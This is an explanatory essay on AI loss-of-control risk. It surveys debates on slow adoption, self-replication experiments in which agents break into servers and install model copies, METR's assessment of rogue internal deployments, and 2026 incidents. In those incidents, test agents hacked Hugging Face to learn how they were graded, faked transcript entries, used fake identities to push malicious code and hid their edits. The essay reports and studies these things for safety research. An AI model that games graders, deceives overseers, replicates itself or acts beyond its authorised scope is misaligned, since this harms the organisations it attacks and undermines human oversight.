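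A person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think few real tasks are like chess. In forecasting elections, for example, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they think trained people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

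The disagreement with Karnofsky is partly about whether people's own AI systems would help them against a hostile one. With that help, people could match the hostile system, but Karnofsky assumes in his scenario that they would not have it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

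Slow adoption would give people time to catch dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that takes orders so literally would fail many such early tests.

An AI system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass tests on small jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an important engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it. Defenders can inspect the inside of an AI system, which they can't do with a human spy. But good behaviour in small jobs is less reassuring if the system can recognise when it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly do.

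AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of this view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can work without alignment (training a system to want what its developers intend). Hospitals and courts are among the most cautious users of new technology, and others take more risks. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. The company briefly took it down, and people kept using it when it returned. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

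More importantly, the argument from slow adoption covers only the power people choose to give AI. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before electricity was much use to them, but an AI agent that breaks into a factory's computers does not have to wait for the owner to adopt it.

To stop intruders, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model, such as giving each program only the access it needs. They also expect AI to help defenders. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, which helped it find security flaws that it could fix before attackers exploited them. This protection depends on defenders having tools as good as the attackers' and installing fixes in time.

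Narayanan and Kapoor apply the term "speculative risk" to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk in this sense need not be small, and a 2% chance was a good reason to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research and stronger defences, but they oppose restricting who can build powerful AI, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure. AI Futures Project objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority.

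Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not address the part of Karnofsky's scenario in which armed forces have already given AI systems control of drones and aircraft.

### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to this and similar incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

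Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were developing and testing models, before any customer used them. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. They now think agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. They also think better agents may give attackers an advantage over defenders, whereas in 2025 they thought AI tended to favour defenders.

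These concessions are substantial because the case for slow adoption was based on the assumption that danger would come mainly from widely used AI, and these agents caused trouble before they were released.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support another of their predictions, that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do great harm. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was relatively small. They believe that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research. They would spend additional money on such controls before alignment. Narayanan still expects the big effects of AI to take decades, as he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026).

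Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about early warnings is hard to test against Karnofsky's, because he expected warnings too. In 2022, Karnofsky wrote that AI systems would occasionally get caught stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, and that the world would go on using AI. He compared a takeover to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then act together when they see a chance of success. Incompetent agents would get caught under either account. The accounts differ over whether companies and governments would use the warnings to fix the problem or only remove the failures they can see. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an open question whether the reaction will change companies' behaviour.

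According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many AI safety researchers concluded that alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and that incidents will become more common and more damaging. Security specialists mostly blamed companies for neglecting ordinary precautions. Both groups can be right, since the first is concerned with agents' tendency to misbehave and the second with their opportunity to do so.

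Some insiders went further. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) criticises the public for assuming that the people who build AI must know best. Its criticism is a fair reason to give less weight to insiders' opinions, but it does not weaken any of the six premises.

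### Dependence on the physical world

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. The Live Science opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* lists electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians among the things these systems need, and argues that cutting off one of these would stop a hostile system in most scenarios. It adds that a truly intelligent system would see that destroying its own supply chain is self-defeating.

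One objection is that people could cut the power. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that they would need to trace the harm to a rogue agent, find the hardware it was running on and who was responsible for it, and have some means of forcing that hardware to shut down. Each of these steps could fail if, for example, the agent ran in a data centre in another country. People could in principle turn off every data centre at once, but hospitals, banks and water companies use them too. Cutting the power is most useful early, while there are few machines to find and turning them off causes little disruption.

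The claim that an attack would be self-defeating assumes that the system would try to survive and would plan that far ahead. A system with a narrower goal might do neither. Even a careful system could keep technicians alive and take control of everyone, because it could use people's labour without letting them make decisions. AI's dependence on people is therefore a strong objection to extinction in the near future but a weaker one to a takeover.

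Karnofsky answers that AI systems could earn money and have robots built until they no longer needed people. That would take factories, mines and years of physical work. His figure of 300 million copies is only a count of AI systems, and doesn't show how long the building would take or how people would fail to notice it.

### A dispersed species

People live on every continent, in very different conditions, and some could adapt after almost any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that anyone who claims a disaster would cause human extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself kill everyone. Karnofsky also considers civilisation robust, because it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse, and he thinks most natural disasters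 pose little threat to it.

He replies that AI would be a different kind of danger because it could make plans and develop technology as people do. An asteroid does not look for survivors or change course when people build shelters, so humanity's long record of surviving natural disasters is weak evidence that it would survive an opponent that could respond to what people did.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to use the Earth's resources for its own purposes and to destroy what people need to live, much as builders destroy an anthill that is in the way of a road. They do not think it would need to hunt survivors down. No refuge would be safe from that destruction, however remote. But this answer to the problem of dispersed survivors relies more than any other on the premise that AI could do without people, because the system would need an industry that covered the planet and ran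 without them.

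## Whether AI can keep itself running without an operator

An AI system normally runs on computers that its operator owns or rents, so the operator can stop it by ending a program or closing an account. The system could continue after that only if a copy kept running where the operator could not find or reach it. Self-replication means an AI system copying itself to computers its operator does not control and running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says that METR described "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown by themselves.

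OpenAI and Anthropic used to rank self-replication high in their safety policies. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to the risks it researches, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release. These changes reflect the companies' priorities and don't show that models are bad at replicating. Scores on replication tests have mostly risen since then.

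### What survival takes

To keep running without its operator, an AI system needs a copy of the model, computers to run it on, money or another way to keep those computers, and a way to withstand attempts to shut it down.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a commercial model such as Claude are kept on servers that the developer guards, and an agent running elsewhere only exchanges messages with those servers. Such an agent could copy its scaffold (the software around the model) to another computer, but the copy would stop working as soon as the developer cut off its access. To keep running, it would have to steal the weights or find a substitute model.

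One possible substitute for the original model is a successor that it trains itself. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested several ways for a language model to reproduce, including copying its own weights with small mutations and teaching a "child" from its own output. Small models could replicate and even evolve, and leading models could write such small replicators. But Hintze concludes that reproducing by teaching a successor remains technically and economically infeasible for large models. An easier substitute is an open-weight model given the same instructions. It would usually be less capable than the original but would still pursue the same goal.

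The computers also have to be powerful. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues ran it on two specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model ten times the size would need at least 15 such chips. Most home and office computers therefore cannot host a capable model.

A system could rent suitable computers or break into them. Air and colleagues put the rent for those two chips at $5–8 an hour, or roughly $44,000–70,000 a year. A smaller Qwen model that needs one older chip costs $1–2 an hour to run, or about $9,000–18,000 a year. Plenty of people earn that much working online, so the price alone would not stop a capable agent. It would also have to get past identity checks and keep its payments from attracting attention. Breaking in avoids the rent, but the owner of a hijacked server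 has good reason to investigate unexplained use of an expensive chip.

In either case, people who know nothing about the system would still supply the electricity and replace broken parts.

### Tests of the separate skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a benchmark called RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks test whether an AI agent can obtain model weights and computing power, install a copy of a model and keep it running. One task requires the agent to pass financial services' identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing time from a cloud provider. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when one success in ten attempts at a task counted as a pass.

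That scoring is generous, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Ten attempts are realistic for an agent looking for a cloud provider with lax checks, since a refusal has little consequence, but much less realistic for one trying to steal weights from a company that would investigate the first attempt.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still considers models unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real-world conditions. The news outlet Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* that AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

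Success varied across the skills behind the 60% figure. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five strongest models of the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the computer. An agent needs all of these skills to survive. A hypothetical agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones averages 60%, but its chance of getting through all four in a row is only about 7%. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate.

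### Copying as a single task

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-copying. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024) reported that two systems, using open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, could already copy themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the experiment to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

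Pan and colleagues told each system to replicate itself onto a second device but did not explain how. The system had to work out which software was missing, transfer the weights, and start the model and scaffold. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running on the second device and answered queries, without human intervention. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 systems replicated themselves. The success rate tended to rise with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

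Ten trials are too few to measure success rates precisely. A system that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of about 25%, so some of the 21 failures may have been due to chance.

A bigger problem is that these results are hard to reconcile with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues think the companies were too optimistic, and complain that they published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to check. But even the strongest models in the Fudan experiment ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards, so the most likely explanation is that Fudan's version of the task was easier.

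The set-up supports that explanation. Both devices were containers, isolated virtual computers on the researchers' own server, and the system already had access to the second one. It did not have to break in or pay rent, and nobody was trying to stop it. The experiment showed that these systems could move to another device when they already had access to it.

Some follow-up trials were harder. In one, the second device lacked software and disk space and had a restricted network. In another, the instructions told the system to avoid being shut down. Pan and colleagues observed successes in both, so the ability does not depend on ideal conditions. However, the obstacles were technical and did not change in response to the agent's actions.

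Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on replication "speculative" because the Fudan study suggested that AI systems could replicate and RepliBench suggested that they could not. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Both results can be true: the systems could copy themselves onto a device they had access to, but were not yet good enough at everything else that survival requires.

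### Breaking in and copying, with 2026 models

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the break-in with the copying in May 2026. They set up a server running a web application with one deliberate security flaw and told an agent to break in and install a working copy of a model there. No person helped after the initial instruction. They ran more than 1,000 experiments across the project. The table shows some of the results for the basic version, excluding runs in which the model refused.

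| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

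The Claude models could already break into this server in 2025, and almost all of their later improvement was in installing the copy. Installation was one of the stages at which AISI had found models weakest a few months earlier. Models can evidently catch up at a weak stage within a year, so a safety argument that depends on their failing at one such stage may not hold for long.

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% result is for installing another model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copying itself. The researchers gave it Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The result for Claude shows that a leading model could set up a weaker substitute, but the experiment did not test whether it could steal its own weights from Anthropic.

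Excluding refusals raises some models' success rates considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate falls from 19% to 7%. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of capability, since a system trying to escape would not refuse. Refusals also give little protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training.

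Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. The model broke into the second computer, installed itself and passed the instruction on, and its copies did the same until it was running on all four. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. The experiment showed that such a chain is possible but did not measure how often it would succeed. In container tests where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

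The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion-detection software, and each stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent where to find its target, so they did not test whether it could find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. They think finding such servers would probably be the main bottleneck on the real internet.

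### Holding out against defenders

Uuk and colleagues object that the gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "remains substantial". The Palisade experiments, which came after the period their review covers, narrowed that gap by showing breaking in, copying and continuing the chain together. But none of these experiments included a person looking for the copies. Even the test under "persistent termination threats" in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from February 2026, uses an automated process that periodically scales down the agent's services to reclaim resources and doesn't investigate as a security team would.

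A little arithmetic shows what defenders have to achieve. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack on a suitable server produces a working copy, and let $n$ be the number of suitable servers that each copy attacks before someone removes it. On average, a copy leaves $ns$ new ones, so the population grows only if

$$ns > 1$$

At the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers on average to replace itself, compared with about 17 at the self-launching chain's 6%. Defenders don't have to catch every copy at once, as long as they keep the average number of new copies each one makes below one.

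Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. A copy could make at least 240 attempts in that time, so time would not help defenders much at present. They would have to rely on the shortage of suitable targets, which gets worse as the copies spread and compete for the same servers. Once a security team has found one copy, it can also warn others about the flaw that let the copy in.

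This might not end the matter quickly. The copies in the Palisade experiments were set up differently from one another, which makes them harder to recognise, and data centres that do AI work routinely handle large transfers of model weights. Models are also getting better at a given size, so more computers will be able to host a capable one. Air and colleagues conclude that a replicating population would have no single off switch. Ordinary computer worms don't have one either, and people have contained many of them, but an ordinary worm cannot look for a new flaw after defenders fix the old one.

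Experiments may never settle whether AI can keep itself running without an operator. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. It would be irresponsible, for instance, to release a replicating agent onto the internet to see whether security teams can stop it. The fact that no one has shown an agent succeeding against active defenders is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if people had tried many times and failed.

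A person who released such an agent on purpose could supply an open-weight model, the first computer and some money. The agent would then start with much of what an escaped system would have to acquire by itself, but it would still face the same defenders.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

When an AI company uses an agent for its own work, it has already loaded the model onto its servers, pays the bills and lets the agent start programs. A rogue deployment there could run without stolen weights or income, but it would still need enough unnoticed computing time and some way to withstand a search.

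METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI could keep itself running without an operator at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not.

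This is the best evidence available on whether AI agents could survive against defenders, because METR considered real companies with real monitoring. It is still a judgement about what agents could do, as METR did not observe a rogue deployment resisting a shutdown. The finding also fits the results from outside the companies, which showed that starting a copy had become easier than keeping one running.

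METR calls the exercise a pilot and openly acknowledges its limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. METR also wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report.

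These limits make it hard for outsiders to judge any one company, and they must trust METR that nothing important is missing. The limits matter less for the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since the companies had no obvious interest in making their agents look more dangerous. The reassuring finding, that the deployments would not be robust, depends more on what the companies chose to disclose about their defences.

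It may also go out of date sooner. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after the assessment and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The assessment also predates the July attack on Hugging Face.

Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence is growing that AI systems can undermine control, but that current systems are still not capable enough to cause a loss of control. A report that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with contributions from more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials, repeated this judgement. A few copies of a small model on badly defended servers would fall far short of a loss of control, even if they ran for weeks before anyone found them.

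## What AI agents have done without being asked

The agents in the copying experiments were following instructions, so those experiments did not measure propensity. Most of the detailed public evidence about propensity comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong between April and July 2026. In each test, a company or government body told agents to break into a practice target, and some of the agents went after real organisations or people.

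METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. These incidents show that such behaviour is not isolated, but it is impossible to tell how common it is without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

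### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through a particular security flaw. To succeed, an agent had to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. Its instructions were to use only the intended flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

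Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. Some had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were meant to exploit gave no access to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents found that it could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and it asked for help. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

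The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they believed the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, and submitting the calculated flags would have earned a perfect score. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected. Some developed a way to fake entries in their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain small tests of this method.

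This search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier runs that would show how the grading worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others left their own tasks to join in, bringing the total to about 700. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, along with credentials and some private data. They went from a single point of entry to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also misused accounts and a customer's system at other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

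Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them, so nobody knows how much further they would have gone. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems started a separate investigation, which led OpenAI to its own agents the next day.

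Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board since May, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the package store, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant.

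### Other tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company.

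In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. The model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

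The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

AISI reports a similar experience with its own tests in its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran seven models a total of 122 times on a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. The prompt listed several systems as out of bounds but, as OpenAI points out in its own account, did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

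In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

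The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases the attempts nearly succeeded and only human vigilance stopped them.

More cases emerged over the following weeks. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes an OpenAI model that found and used credentials for a real website after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

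### How often it happens

Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations and found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI counted any unsanctioned action and found it in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. The two rates can't be compared, because the definitions and conditions differed. All of AISI's agents had open internet access, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may have offered no route to a real target. Each rate measures propensity under particular conditions, and models probably have no propensity independent of conditions.

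In AISI's results, one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) involved unsanctioned actions. This comparison is rough because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos agent, and later agents picked up what it had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent.

It is also uncertain whether newer models behave better. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its most recent model was the only one of the three to stop when it recognised a real target, but the evidence is three incidents that differed in many other ways.

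Simulations allow cleaner comparisons between models because researchers can put each one in the same situation many times without risk to anyone. But the number of completed attacks still depends on both a model's propensity to attack and its capability to succeed. If two models each tried to attack in 30% of runs, but one nearly always succeeded and the other succeeded one time in five, the first would complete about five times as many attacks.

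In the November 2026 preprint *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues scored 13 models separately on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. They also ran the models through 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it completed a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. The combined score correlated with the failure rate at 0.84, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95.

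GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed considerably more often. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference in evading the monitor. Developers may therefore be able to improve behaviour somewhat without making their models less capable. But the researchers built a motive and a chance to escape notice into every scenario, so the failure rates don't show how often such situations come up in ordinary work.

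### What the agents were after

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls incidents like these "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The name fits the simplest explanation, that the agents went too far in pursuing an assigned task.

Impossible tasks provide the best evidence for this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. AISI accidentally worded some of its prompts so that agents believed there was no permitted solution, and it suspects this pushed them towards worse behaviour. But it doesn't think this is the whole explanation, because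 in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

Many of the agents on the message board had concluded that their task was impossible and were trying to get a pass anyway. That looks less like eagerness to do the task and more like reward-seeking, in which a model has learned in training to aim for a good score by whatever means works.

OpenAI found support for this when it reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs on it. The agent instead gained access to the program and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which its interface did not allow. It took full control of the computer to change the time, and again received a reward. OpenAI also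 found that both cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more frequent as training went on, as one would expect if training had taught the behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues also used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most had more than one reason for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
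| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators classified around 60% of the agents as motivated mainly by the grader, and roughly 30% as motivated mainly by solutions or earlier attempts. They did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

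Reward-seeking does not easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of success. Several crashed or ended their runs in experiments that could only help other agents learn about the grader, sometimes after another agent pressed them to. Many of them thought they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to channels they improvised. Even so, hundreds of agents with separate tasks ended up working towards a common goal that no person had given them.

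Little in the agents' writing suggests that they had a lasting goal of their own that they would carry from one task to the next, which would be more alarming. Their pursuit of credentials and access does resemble a search for power, but almost everything they wrote about it was tied to the test. One leading coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents failed to find any connection to the ExploitGym targets. The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks and deceive the grader, but they seldom discussed hiding from people, and they wrote down their deceptions openly. Anthropic likewise saw no sign in its own incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

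Reward-seeking, made worse by unusual persistence, best fits the evidence on the Hugging Face attack. A false belief about the environment explains much of what happened in Anthropic's incidents. Neither conclusion is secure. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model themselves, and they did not investigate whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

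Knowing that the attack was wrong rarely stopped the agents for long. They often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one declined to take part for that reason. Another avoided deleting or restarting servers, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it," and concluded, "We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

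An agent doesn't need a goal of its own to be dangerous. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, until recently head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks. The agent's motive matters more for choosing a remedy. Solvable tasks and clear limits should help a good deal if the agent is over-eager, less if it has learned to pursue a high score, and hardly at all if it is waiting for a chance to pursue a goal of its own.

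### Safeguards and slow detection

Nobody died in these incidents, and the damage was small by the standards of ordinary cybercrime. For their tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work in the versions customers use, because they wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

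OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how much the missing protections mattered. When it gave a model the software and standing instructions that customers of its programming agent get, the model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This suggests that the summer's incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave. But customers use agents far more than testers do, and a hundred times as many runs at a hundredth of the rate would produce the same expected number of incidents.

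Transformer replies that better testing won't solve the problem, because models outside the laboratory routinely have internet access. Some customers and company employees can use versions without the cybersecurity safeguards, and open-weight models with similar abilities may soon be available to everyone. The models in AISI's tests had also received training meant to make them honest. One agent carried on even after noting that it was on "real GitHub", the site that hosts the open-source project. AISI is more cautious, calling the evidence about what the agents understood mixed.

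The delays in noticing are harder to excuse. AISI took three days, OpenAI took 12 from the first unauthorised internet access in July, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. This was mainly because nobody was watching the runs as they happened, not because of clever concealment. The agents at OpenAI made little effort to hide from people. An agent trying to hide would have had at least as long before anyone noticed, which makes it easier to believe METR's earlier finding that small rogue deployments were plausible.

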